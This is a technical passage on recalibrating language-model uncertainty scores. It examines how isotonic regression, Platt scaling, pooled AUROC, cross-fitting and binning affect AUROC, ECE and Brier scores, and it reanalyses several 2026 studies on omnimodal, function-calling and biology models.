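Berta and colleagues conclude that isotonic regression keeps or improves AUROC and that the non-decreasing constraint prevents overfitting. However, the AUROC guarantee covers only the answers used for the fit, and the constraint does not fully prevent overfitting, because taking the convex hull of the ROC curve removes dips whether they are real or arose by chance. If the scores are unrelated to correctness and half of the answers are correct, the AUROC of the raw scores averages 0.5. After isotonic regression, the AUROC on the same answers averages about 0.57 with 100 answers and 0.53 with 1,000, but on new answers it still averages 0.5.

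On new data, whether isotonic regression raises or lowers AUROC depends on how accuracy varies with the raw score within each flat step. If accuracy rises slightly with the score, as it usually does for a reasonable method, the ties discard a little useful ordering and AUROC tends to fall. But if a model is right less often when it writes "100" than when it writes "95", the raw order is wrong there, and tying the two scores improves AUROC.

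The ties also leave fewer distinct thresholds to choose from. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that any threshold on the output of a non-decreasing map selects the same answers as some threshold on the raw score. The reverse is not true when the map has flat steps. A threshold on the six raw scores can keep any number of answers from one to six, but a threshold on the fitted values can keep only two, four or six.

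Software that computes the area under the risk–coverage curve by sorting may then give a result that depends on the order of rows in a file. With the third and fourth answers tied, the area is 0.247 if the incorrect one comes first and 0.192 if the correct one does. One remedy is to keep both the raw score and the recalibrated probability for each answer, ranking by the raw score and reporting the probability.

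### Negative slopes

If the slope γ of a Platt curve is negative, the curve reverses the order of every pair of different scores, and AUROC becomes one minus its original value. The software may not warn the user when this happens.

Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested uncertainty methods on models that accept text, images and sound. They fitted Platt scaling to each method and wrote that this does not affect AUROC because the map is monotone. But on audio questions answered by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, several of their fitted slopes were negative, which reverses the order of the scores. The table shows three of these slopes, with the AUROC that the reversed scores would have.

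| Method, audio questions | Fitted slope | AUROC, raw scores | AUROC after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency (agreement between six answers) | −0.56 | 0.451 | 0.549 |
| UMPIRE (uses a model's internal states) | −0.19 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| Two-Step CoT (asks the model for a probability) | −1.09 | 0.544 | 0.456 |

The last column is approximate, because the raw AUROCs average 100 random splits of the data, while each slope comes from one set of 200 labelled questions. The running text gives −0.67 rather than −0.56 for self-consistency, which makes no difference here. Still, the claim that Platt scaling leaves AUROC unaffected is false for these methods. Platt scaling would have raised the AUROC of self-consistency, whose scores ranked answers in the wrong direction, and lowered the other two. Ghinassi and colleagues computed their published AUROCs from the scores before Platt scaling,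 so the mistake does not affect them.

UMPIRE can have a negative γ even though its AUROC of 0.632 means that correct answers tend to score higher, because the sign of γ depends on mean scores, not ranks. γ is negative exactly when incorrect answers have the higher mean score on the calibration set. Suppose four correct answers score 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and two incorrect ones score 0.5 each. The AUROC is 0.75, but the mean score is 0.45 for the correct answers and 0.50 for the incorrect ones, so Platt scaling reverses the order and AUROC drops to 0.25. Outliers like the 0 may explain UMPIRE's slope, because Ghinassi and colleagues set its confidence to 0 whenever they could not extract the internal states. The other possible explanation is chance.

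When a score is weak, the fitted slope is often negative by chance, which reverses the ranking. For a method with a true AUROC of 0.55, normally distributed scores and 80% accuracy, this happens about 16% of the time with 200 labels and about 31% of the time with 50.

Cavus (2026), in *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, also describes Platt scaling and beta calibration as preserving the ranking, unlike isotonic regression. The paper's formulas require a and b to be non-negative for beta calibration but put no condition on Platt's slope. Requiring that slope to be non-negative would turn a negative slope into zero, which gives every answer the same probability and an AUROC of 0.5. This is safer when labels are few. If a large calibration set shows a clearly negative slope, the score is inverted on that kind of question, and a paper should report this instead of letting Platt scaling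 correct it without mention.

### Separate maps and pooled AUROC

Researchers often fit one recalibration map per dataset and then compute a single AUROC over all the answers. Each map keeps the order within its dataset, but an answer from one dataset can move past one from another in the combined ranking.

The effect can be very large. Suppose that a score contains no information at all and has the same distribution on two datasets of 100 answers each. The model gets 90 answers right on the easy dataset and 30 on the hard one. The pooled AUROC of the raw scores is 0.5. The right map for the easy dataset is a constant 0.9 and for the hard one a constant 0.3. After recalibration, the 9,600 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer divide as follows:

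- 6,300 pairs have a correct easy answer and an incorrect hard one, and count 1;
- 3,000 pairs come from the same dataset, and count one half;
- 300 pairs have a correct hard answer and an incorrect easy one, and count 0.

The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.81, although the scores still cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within either dataset. All of the improvement comes from knowing which dataset a question belongs to.

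Pooling different types of questions can distort a comparison between methods even without recalibration. In Ghinassi and colleagues' study, accuracy ranged from about 40% on open-ended questions to more than 80% on visual ones. With Gemini's answers, a method that measures how widely the sampled answers spread had a pooled AUROC of 0.637, and one that checks the reasoning against the images and sound had 0.612. Averaging the AUROCs of the four question types reversed the order, to 0.602 and 0.610. Ghinassi and colleagues attribute the first method's pooled lead largely to its higher scores on the easier types, and they use the average as their main result.

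Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) defend the pooled AUROC in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. They studied models that call software functions, where a user must decide whether to execute each call. A user who applies one threshold to every kind of task needs scores that are comparable across tasks, and a separate AUROC for each task doesn't measure this. The pooled AUROC can even be lower than the AUROC for every individual task. For example, the average log-probability of the generated tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.76 on four kinds of task and 0.71 on all four combined. These are averages over eight models, and the differences are small compared with the sampling error for a single model.

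For example, two equally large tasks might have the same accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75 each, with every score on one task higher than every score on the other. Half of the correct–incorrect pairs then combine answers from different tasks, and the correct answer has the higher score in half of those. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the tasks are otherwise alike, fitting a separate map to each puts the scores on a common scale and restores the pooled AUROC to 0.75.

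A rise in pooled AUROC after recalibrating each group separately may be useful in practice if the user knows which group each new question belongs to, but it is not evidence for the uncertainty method. Two measurements help separate the method's contribution from the effect of knowing the group. One is the AUROC within each group, and the other is the pooled AUROC of a baseline that gives every answer its group's accuracy as its confidence. In the example with the easy and hard datasets, this baseline already reaches 0.81.

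Rescaling each dataset's scores to run from 0 to 1 has the same effect on a pooled AUROC, because the map is strictly increasing within each dataset but differs between datasets.

### Cross-fitted maps

Cross-fitting also uses several maps, one for each fold of the data. The resulting changes in order don't quite cancel out, even though the folds are random, because a fold with unusually many correct answers leaves unusually few in the data used to fit its map.

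The extreme case is a map that ignores the score and returns the share of correct answers in the rest of the data. If every answer is its own fold, leaving out a correct answer lowers that share and leaving out an incorrect one raises it. Every incorrect answer therefore gets a higher value than every correct one, and AUROC is 0. With two random halves of 500 answers and an overall accuracy of 50%, the same map's AUROC averages about 0.487 instead of 0.5. Giving every fold the same share of correct answers removes this particular bias.

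The effect is much smaller when the scores are informative. Igoe and colleagues cross-fitted Platt scaling over two random halves of each of their three biological domains, for seven models. The largest change in a model's average AUROC was 0.003, from 0.661 to 0.658, and the other averages changed by less than 0.001. The order of the seven models stayed the same. Within a single domain, the largest change was about 0.006. They explain that the two halves have different maps, which can reorder answers across the halves. All seven averages fell, as expected from the bias, but the changes were much smaller than the sampling error of more than 0.01 on either side.

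The model with the largest change also had the lowest AUROC. One would expect this, because recalibration fits a flat map to a weak score, and a small difference in intercept between folds then outweighs a large difference in score. Computing AUROC on the raw scores or separately within each fold avoids the problem.

If five folds produce five strictly increasing maps, averaging their outputs for the same score preserves the ranking, because the average is also strictly increasing. Averaging recalibrated classifiers, as Kull and colleagues did in their 2017 experiments, can change the ranking because each classifier has its own score.

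Suppose that two classifiers give answer A scores of 0.9 and 0.4 and answer B scores of 0.7 and 0.7, so B has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.65. The second classifier is overconfident, and a beta map with a = b = 0.5 changes its 0.4 to 0.45 and its 0.7 to 0.60. Now A has the higher average, 0.67 to 0.65. The new ranking may well be better, but its AUROC is that of a different score from the original average. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that the average of several calibrated scores is generally not calibrated either, so it may need another map.

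### Rescaling before the score exists

Temperature scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence if it is applied to the logits used to compute the confidence score, but not if it is applied to the score itself.

When questions have more than two answer options, temperature scaling can change their order when ranked by top probability, because the new top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. Suppose the options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 on one question and 0.55, 0.45 and 0 on another. The first question has the higher top probability, but at a temperature of 2 the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.53, so the order reverses. The same issue arises at every token of a language model's written answer. A temperature applied to the token logits changes each token's probability by an amount that depends on the alternative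 tokens, and the effects accumulate differently in different answers.

How the token log-probabilities are combined matters for the same reason. In Ye and colleagues' study, their sum had an AUROC of 0.76 on all the tasks combined, compared with 0.71 for their average. Unlike a change of scale, dividing by the number of tokens can reorder the answers, because the divisor differs between them.

Such changes don't always affect the ranking much. When Ye and colleagues summed the score over only the tokens that carry the meaning of a function call, calibration improved and AUROC stayed about the same. An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove that an operation was a monotone map, because individual answers may have changed places with offsetting effects on AUROC.

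### Histogram binning

Histogram binning divides the range of scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of calibration-set answers in its bin that are correct. It creates ties within bins, as isotonic regression does on its steps, but its bins don't depend on the labels.

This can lower AUROC substantially when scores are crowded together. Suppose that 80% of the correct answers and 80% of the incorrect ones have confidences above 0.9, and the raw AUROC among those answers is 0.7. With ten equal-width bins, they all fall in one bin, which holds 64% of the correct–incorrect pairs. By the formula for ties, this bin alone lowers the overall AUROC by 0.64 × 0.2, or about 0.13. Berta and colleagues warn that fixed bins adapt very poorly to skewed scores and can seriously harm performance.

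Histogram binning can also reverse the order of whole bins, because it doesn't require accuracy to rise with confidence. If two neighbouring bins have true accuracies of 0.60 and 0.65 and each holds 100 calibration answers, chance puts them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. This reverses the ranking of every pair of answers with one in each bin. As with isotonic regression, a reversal improves AUROC on the calibration set whether or not it reflects a real difference in accuracy.

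### Rounding and saturation

A strictly increasing map may still produce ties when it is implemented on a computer. Rounding recalibrated probabilities to two decimal places leaves only 25 possible values in Luo and colleagues' range of 0.38 to 0.62. Log-odds maps often need extreme scores to be clipped, for example at 0.001 and 0.999, which ties all the scores beyond each limit.

Floating-point rounding can create ties between different probabilities. In double precision, the S-shaped curve returns exactly 1 once the log-odds exceed about 37, which few maps produce. Rounding to 1 starts at much lower log-odds in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. Its largest value below 1 is about 0.996, so it stores every probability above roughly 0.998 as 1. A very confident model can assign probabilities this high to a large share of its answers. Computing AUROC from the log-odds instead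 of the probabilities avoids most of these ties.

### Telling a tie effect from a bug

To test whether a change in AUROC comes entirely from ties, one can sort the answers by recalibrated probability and break ties by raw score. For a single non-decreasing map, this reproduces the raw order, so AUROC must return to its original value. In the six-answer example, it returns to 0.889 on the fitting labels and to 1 on the new ones.

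| Result on the same answers | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| AUROC agrees to many decimal places | One strictly increasing map |
| New AUROC is one minus the old | Negative slope, or a measure of uncertainty in place of confidence |
| AUROC changes, and breaking ties by raw score restores it | Flat steps, rounding or saturation |
| AUROC changes, and breaking ties does not restore it | Several maps, histogram binning, rescaling before the scores were combined, or an error such as misaligned rows |

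The effect of ties on AUROC can still mislead if the map was fitted on the same answers used to compute AUROC, so a rise is informative only when measured on answers left out of the fit.

In *Pinocchio*, isotonic regression raised the AUROC of the confidences that language models stated in words from 0.610 to 0.644 on 1,953 test responses, a change large enough to be worth testing. Platt scaling left it at 0.610, as the invariance requires. Most of the rise came from one of the three models, Qwen3.5, whose AUROC went from 0.569 to 0.659. The other two models' AUROCs rose by 0.002 and 0.009.

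Ties could account for this. The change can't exceed half the share of pairs on the same step, so an increase of 0.034 requires at least 7% of pairs to share a step, and Qwen3.5's increase of 0.090 requires 18%. Both are easy to reach when models state only a few different confidences. Fitting and testing on the same responses is a less likely explanation. With random scores and a sample of this size, it would add only about 0.02 to the overall AUROC. It would also give an ECE of exactly zero, but the reported ECE is 0.009.

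If ties caused the increase in AUROC, then Qwen3.5 was probably right less often at some higher stated confidences than at lower ones, and the flat steps corrected a real fault in the ordering. Using separate maps for different groups of questions could also produce a similar increase. Breaking the ties by raw score would distinguish the two explanations, because the AUROC would return to 0.610 if ties were the cause but generally not if separate maps were.

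## When recalibration hides or reverses differences between uncertainty methods

Before recalibration, one uncertainty method can score better than another because its probabilities are better scaled or because it discriminates better. Recalibration removes most of the first advantage but has little effect on the second. The Brier score is the sum of calibration loss and refinement loss, so recalibration can reverse a comparison when the method with the better raw score has the higher refinement loss.

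### What recalibration cannot remove

Take a random answer with score S and label Y, and let C = P(Y = 1 | S) be the share of answers with that score that are correct. The Brier score is then

E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)],

where E is the average over all answers. The first term is the calibration loss and the second is the refinement loss. The best possible recalibration map returns C, which makes the first term zero. Any other map g adds E[(g(S) − C)²], and no map gets below E[C(1 − C)]. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give this result for all proper scoring rules and credit it to work by Berta and others from 2025.

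They also split the refinement loss in two. Let Q be the probability that an answer is correct given everything one can observe about the question. Then

E[C(1 − C)] = E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)].

The term E[(C − Q)²] is the grouping loss, which comes from giving the same score to answers with different chances of being right. A better uncertainty method can reduce it, but recalibration can't, because its only input is the score. The term E[Q(1 − Q)] is the uncertainty that remains even with all the observable information.

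Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate this with an example in which half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets 90% of the easy ones right and 10% of the hard ones. One method gives every answer a confidence of 0.5, while another gives 0.9 on easy questions and 0.1 on hard ones.

| | Constant 0.5 | Score that knows the type |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.16 | 0 |
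| Remaining uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Log loss | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In 81% of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct one is easy and the incorrect one hard, so the correct one scores higher. Another 18% of pairs are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9.

Now suppose the second method still recognises the type but is badly overconfident, giving 0.99 to easy questions and 0.80 to hard ones.

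| | Constant 0.5 | Overconfident score | The same score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.395 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.339 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Before recalibration, the constant has the better ECE and Brier score. Afterwards, the other method has the better Brier score and the ECEs are equal. The difference between two raw Brier scores is the difference in calibration loss plus the difference in refinement loss. Perfect recalibration removes the calibration difference, so the order reverses whenever the two differences have opposite signs and the calibration difference is larger in magnitude. ECE has no refinement part, so after recalibration it reflects only sampling noise and any misfit of the recalibration map.

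Ranking methods by their recalibrated Brier scores is therefore an attempt to rank them by refinement loss. It works if the error left by each recalibration map, E[(g(S) − C)²], is small compared with the differences in refinement loss between methods.

Refinement loss and AUROC can rank methods differently. Suppose half of 100 answers are correct. Method A gives one score to 20 answers, all of them correct, and a lower score to the other 80, of which 30 are correct. Method B gives one score to 50 answers, 72% of them correct, and a lower score to the other 50, of which 28% are correct. B has the higher AUROC, 0.72 to 0.70, but A has the lower Brier score after perfect recalibration, 0.188 to 0.202. A is also better for someone who can act on only a few answers and needs those to be right.

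### Eleven methods before and after Platt scaling

Ghinassi and colleagues compared uncertainty methods for language models before and after recalibration. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the open model MiniCPM-o 4.5 answer each of 3,730 questions about sounds and images six times, then scored the most common answer with a range of methods. They fitted Platt scaling separately for each method and each of four question types, using 20% of the questions, and measured ECE on the remaining questions from all four types together.

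After recalibration, ECE fell from values as high as 0.63 to between 0.007 and 0.072 across eleven methods and both models. The table shows the results for six of the methods on Gemini's answers. The middle three involve asking the model about its confidence. The combined embedding score weights the votes of the six answers by how coherent the reasoning is and how well that reasoning matches the sounds and images.

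| Method | ECE before | ECE after | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC of the four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 0.292 | 0.059 | 0.599 | 0.593 |
| Level-based (one of five verbal levels) | 0.251 | 0.009 | 0.528 | 0.523 |
| Self-Probing | 0.252 | 0.007 | 0.584 | 0.580 |
| Two-Step CoT | 0.253 | 0.009 | 0.545 | 0.544 |
| UMPIRE (internal states) | 0.632 | 0.013 | 0.596 | 0.583 |
| Combined embedding score | 0.287 | 0.072 | 0.608 | 0.605 |

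The three methods with the lowest ECE after Platt scaling have the three lowest AUROCs, and the method with the highest AUROC has the highest ECE. Someone choosing by recalibrated ECE alone would pick Self-Probing or one of two methods that are barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

Ghinassi and colleagues conclude that most of the large differences in ECE before Platt scaling came from the scales of the scores. They say UMPIRE's ECE of 0.632 should not count as a real weakness. They also warn against interpreting a low ECE after recalibration without the AUROC, since a nearly constant forecast would also have a low ECE.

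Their point about scales is stronger than it may seem, because the ECEs in the "before" column were computed from rescaled scores. The methods produce quantities as different as vote shares and distances, so Ghinassi and colleagues first stretched each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 within each question type. This step can ruin good calibration. If a perfectly calibrated method spreads its confidences evenly between 0.6 and 0.9, stretching turns 0.75 into 0.5 and raises ECE from 0 to about 0.26, which is close to the ECEs they report for the three verbal methods. The stretching also depends on the lowest and highest scores in the test data, so one odd answer can shift the confidences of all the others.

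The paper's main text says the verbal methods' calibration advantage largely disappears after Platt scaling, but its appendix says the advantage survives. The pooled figures support the appendix, since the level-based score led self-consistency by 0.042 before Platt scaling and by 0.050 after.

They attribute the remaining lead to self-consistency and the embedding scores taking only a few distinct values, which they say limits how well a map can calibrate them. But the level-based score took just four distinct values in their data, and its ECE still fell to 0.009. A map can calibrate such a score by sending each value to its observed accuracy. A more likely cause is that a Platt curve fits the vote shares poorly. The map for a nearly uninformative score is almost flat, so it is easier to fit.

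The smallest ECEs are also partly due to luck. If the questions were split at random, with calibration sets of 50 to 296 questions, giving every answer the accuracy of its question type as its confidence would produce an expected ECE of about 0.025. Differences between values like 0.007 and 0.013 are therefore not meaningful.

A Brier score computed after recalibration would have put calibration and discrimination on the same scale here. As a rough estimate, if the scores follow normal distributions, an average AUROC of 0.59 lowers the Brier score by about 0.004 compared with using each question type's accuracy as the confidence. An ECE of 0.059 raises it by about 0.003. After Platt scaling, calibration error may therefore have cancelled most of the benefit of self-consistency's better ranking, and a recalibration map with a better shape might have recovered most of that benefit.

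On MiniCPM's answers, the methods with the lowest and highest ECE after Platt scaling discriminate about equally well within the four question types, where their AUROCs average 0.658 and 0.656. The method with the lowest ECE, 0.016, was an embedding score based on the reasoning step that best matches the sounds or images. Self-Probing had the highest, 0.068. When the question types are pooled, the embedding score's AUROC is 0.463, worse than chance, while Self-Probing's is 0.698, the highest of any method.

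The pooled AUROCs are misleading here because the question types differ in difficulty, a risk that Ghinassi and colleagues point out. On Gemini's answers, the averages are in the same order as the pooled figures, so the contrast between the level-based score and self-consistency does not depend on pooling.

### Thresholds and the choice of score

In their study of function calls, Ye and colleagues argue that recalibration cannot change which uncertainty score is preferable. A strictly monotone map keeps the order of the scores, so it changes the threshold at which a user should decline to execute a call, but not which calls fall below it.

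For example, the average token probability of a call was 0.97 across all tasks, while fewer than 90% of the calls were correct. A user who wanted calls to be right 90% of the time and set a threshold of 0.9 on this score would execute nearly every call. Recalibration would help this user choose a better threshold. Another user might decline the 30% of calls with the lowest scores, which doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Doing this with the best-performing score raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on the hardest of the four kinds of task.

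In this study too, the better-calibrated score had the lower AUROC. The probability of the least likely token in a call had a smooth ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.147 and 0.76 for the probability of the whole call. Ye and colleagues expect recalibration to shrink the differences in calibration error without changing the AUROCs, so the first score would lose most of its advantage and the second would keep its own. They still report calibration errors before recalibration because these describe the scores as the model produces them.

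Their exception is "P(true)", the probability the model gives to its own answer being true. Accuracy rises to about 0.75 at a P(true) of 0.2, falls to 0.63 at 0.5, rises to 0.90 at 0.8 and then falls again. Ye and colleagues write that no monotone map can calibrate such a score.

This holds for strictly monotone maps, which keep different scores apart. Isotonic regression can calibrate by merging different scores into one. If equally many answers score around 0.2 and around 0.5, it may give them all 0.69, and 69% of them are correct. But merging discards the difference in accuracy between the two groups. Each group's accuracy is 0.06 away from 0.69, which adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to the Brier score of those answers. A map that can decrease as well as increase, such as histogram binning, would keep the difference and reorder the answers. Ye and colleagues regard the result as a different uncertainty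 score, which seems right because a user who has the labels to fit the map gets a better ranking than from "P(true)" alone.

Recalibration also doesn't settle which uncertainty method is preferable when metrics disagree. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. A version that Ye and colleagues adapted to function calls had an AUROC of 0.74, below the 0.76 for the probability of the whole call. But when they declined up to 30% of the calls, semantic entropy achieved more of the greatest possible reduction in errors, 0.43 to 0.40. Strictly monotone recalibration changes none of these four numbers, so someone who declines few calls and someone who declines many can still reasonably prefer different scores.

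### Whether raw calibration predicts recalibrated calibration

Researchers found this problem in image classification before language models became the main concern. In 2021, Wang and others reported that regularised networks, which are trained in a way meant to limit overfitting, tend to be well calibrated but that recalibration improves them less. One network could therefore look better than another before recalibration and worse after it.

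Their evidence came from a few cases. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 6,466 network designs trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The Kendall correlation between the networks' ECE rankings before and after temperature scaling was almost zero. This correlation is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so the better calibrated of two networks had about an even chance of being the worse calibrated one after temperature scaling. The results were similar on two other image datasets and among eleven vision transformers.

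Some of this reshuffling is probably measurement noise. After temperature scaling, the true calibration errors are small, and ECE then depends heavily on the choice of bins. Tao and colleagues found that the recalibrated ECEs doubled with 100 bins and were five times as large with 500. Rankings based on 100 bins barely agreed with those based on 500. When two measurements of the same recalibrated networks hardly correlate, neither can be expected to correlate well with raw ECE. The study is good evidence that raw ECE doesn't predict measured ECE after recalibration, but not that the true order of the networks is random.

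Two of the language-model studies allow a similar check, by counting how many pairs keep their order in the published calibration errors.

| | Pairs that kept their order |
|---|---|
| Ghinassi and colleagues, eleven methods on Gemini's answers | 36 of 55 |
| Ghinassi and colleagues, eleven methods on MiniCPM's answers | 30 of 55 |
| Igoe and colleagues, seven models | 17 of 21 |

If the order after recalibration were random, about half of the 55 pairs of methods would keep their original order. The share that do is close to half on MiniCPM's answers and somewhat higher on Gemini's. Six of the eleven methods are variants of one embedding approach, so the pairs contain much less information than 55 independent comparisons would.

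The seven models kept their order much more often. Three of them had been trained for this task, which improved both their raw calibration and their ranking of the hypotheses. Raw calibration error can predict the order after recalibration when a third factor, such as training, affects both, but it predicts that order poorly when it mostly reflects the scale of a method's scores.

### Models trained for calibration

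In their study of biological hypotheses, Igoe and colleagues recalibrated all seven models, trained and untrained, so it is the best of these studies for seeing how recalibration affects a proper score. They trained three versions of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, called Ibis0. Two state a probability in words, with or without reasoning first, and were rewarded for a low Brier score. The third, the classifier, outputs a number directly and was trained to minimise log loss.

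| Model | Brier score, raw | Brier score, recalibrated | AUROC, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |
| Ibis0 without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0 with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |

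Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four untrained models and by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the trained ones. Always answering 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25. All four untrained models scored worse than that before recalibration and better afterwards. Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses better than one of the trained models did, but its raw score could make its answers look useless.

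After recalibration, the seven models rank in the same order by Brier score as by AUROC. Before recalibration, Ibis0 with reasoning had a better Brier score than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, although both had higher AUROCs. Afterwards, both had better Brier scores than Ibis0. GPT-5.6-sol's lead is less than 0.001 and means little. Claude's lead is 0.0065, and the 95% intervals for Claude and Ibis0 overlap. The overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, because both models judged the same hypotheses and an interval for the difference could be much narrower.

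The averages also hide differences between the three fields of biology. For drug responses in cancer cells, Ibis0 with reasoning stayed ahead of Claude after recalibration, with 0.216 against 0.223. For links between genetic variants and traits, Claude was ahead even before recalibration. The order reversed in only one field, the genes that cancer cells depend on, where Claude went from 0.292 to 0.179 and Ibis0 with reasoning went from 0.183 to 0.182.

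Recalibrating the untrained models also shows how much of the benefit of training came from adjusting the scale of their confidences. Training lowered the Brier score of Qwen3 with reasoning by 0.090, and a two-parameter map alone lowered it by 0.083, or 91% as much. Without reasoning, the map achieved 73% of the benefit of training. The remainder came mostly from better discrimination, which no map could have provided. Someone who saw only the raw scores would greatly overestimate how much biology the reasoning model learned from training.

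A comparison can also mislead if only some of the models are recalibrated. When Igoe and colleagues recalibrated the classifier, its calibration error fell from 0.066 to 0.021. GPT-5.6-sol's error was 0.024 after Platt scaling, so the difference between the two recalibrated models is well within the margin of error. Comparing GPT-5.6-sol's recalibrated error with the classifier's raw error would instead suggest that a general-purpose model is better calibrated than one trained for the task.

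### The case for comparing raw scores

Raw calibration matters most when no labels will be available for recalibration. Someone who asks a chatbot a medical question sees its stated confidence but has no calibration set to correct it with. Igoe and colleagues point out that a laboratory using a new kind of experiment likewise has no past outcomes to fit a recalibration map on, and that a map fitted on other experiments may be wrong for it.

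Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, make raw ECE their main measure because they consider AUROC, which ignores calibration, of limited use when new questions differ from those tested before. Their method traces the model's attention back from the final answer to the few tokens that mattered most in the reasoning, then computes a probability from those tokens and the answer.

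Whether their method won depended on the measure. These were the results for one variant of it and two other methods, averaged over nine models on a set of competition mathematics problems.

| | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole response | 0.790 | 0.500 |
| Attention-based score (similarity variant) | 0.680 | 0.216 |
| Self-consistency over five answers | 0.795 | 0.158 |

Li and colleagues argue convincingly against showing users the probability of the whole response. It is the product of the probabilities of hundreds of tokens, so it is close to zero for almost every answer, right or wrong. They also attribute much of its high AUROC to length, because wrong answers tend to be longer and longer answers get lower probabilities. On a set of mixed reasoning problems, where lengths differed less, its AUROC was 0.636, compared with 0.651 for the attention-based score.

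But a user with labels would conclude the opposite about the mathematics problems. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance on some scale, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a recalibrated Brier score of about 0.187 and an AUROC of 0.68 to about 0.225. The probability of the whole response would then be clearly better, even though its raw ECE is more than twice as high. Length may be a crude signal, but it remains useful as long as wrong answers continue to be longer.

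The raw ECEs in this study also don't measure how well calibrated the methods would be for a user who sees all the answers, because Li and colleagues discarded answers until half of those left were correct. On such a set, a constant confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, which is lower than the ECE of every method in the table. Balancing can also make a well-calibrated method look poorly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a method gives every answer a confidence of 0.8, which is perfectly calibrated. After balancing, half the answers are wrong and the method's ECE is 0.30.

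Any argument for raw comparisons depends on calibration on a benchmark carrying over to the questions people will ask. The evidence for this is mixed. Tao and colleagues found little correlation between networks' ECEs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even though they describe the two sets as having the same images and differing only in their categories. Among the thousand most accurate networks, ECEs on CIFAR-10 and on a reduced version of ImageNet were negatively correlated. The network with the best raw calibration on one task was therefore not a safer choice for another.

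Igoe and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained the Ibis0 classifier on two fields of biology and tested it on the third, leaving out each field in turn. The classifier kept 58 to 86% of the improvement in calibration loss from training on all three fields, but essentially none of the improvement in discrimination, which is how well it ranked the hypotheses. Its Brier scores on the excluded fields were 0.234, 0.254 and 0.299, so it beat a constant prediction of 0.5, which scores 0.25, on only one of them.

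They also told the untrained models to start from a probability of 0.5. This needs no labels, only the knowledge that half of the hypotheses are true. The instruction improved calibration modestly but made discrimination worse.

### The case for comparing recalibrated scores

Many uncertainty methods don't produce probabilities. An entropy can exceed 1, and the distance between two embeddings has no natural upper limit. Ye and colleagues had to leave all of their entropy-based methods out of the calibration comparison for this reason, and Li and colleagues could not compute an ECE for one of their baselines. Excluding such methods biases the comparison towards scores that happen to lie between 0 and 1. Rescaling the other scores to that range, as Ghinassi and colleagues did, gives them a calibration error that depends mainly on their extreme values. Recalibrating every method in the same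 way is fairer than excluding or rescaling some of them, as long as the intended users will have representative labels.

Even then, a recalibrated comparison depends on the recalibration map. If a Platt curve fits one method's scores but not another's, the poor fit makes the second method look worse, as probably happened to self-consistency in the omnimodal study. Two users of the same method can also need different figures. In Igoe and colleagues' biology task, a laboratory without past outcomes would get Claude Opus 5's raw Brier score of 0.277, while one with about a thousand labelled cases in each field could recalibrate and get 0.200.

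## Recalibrating with few labelled examples

Someone who wants to recalibrate a method often has only a hundred labelled answers. A map fitted on so few answers can be badly wrong by chance, especially if the map is flexible. Whether there are enough answers depends more on how many of them are errors than on the total number.

### Counting errors instead of answers

If a model is right 90% of the time, 100 labelled answers contain about ten errors, and the number can vary from 5 to 15 by chance. A calibration map describes how the error rate changes with the score, so most of the information for fitting it comes from these few errors.

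The slope of a Platt curve shows the effect. Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, and their means are one standard deviation apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The right slope is 1 when the score is measured in standard deviations. The third column of the table gives the standard error of the fitted slope, calculated with the large-sample formula for logistic regression. With only ten incorrect answers, the fitted slope varies somewhat more than this formula gives.

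| Correct answers | Errors | Standard error of the slope | AUROC needed for a slope to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| 990 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

Adding 900 correct answers to the existing 90 barely improves the slope estimate, whereas adding 810 correct answers and 90 errors cuts its standard error by two thirds.

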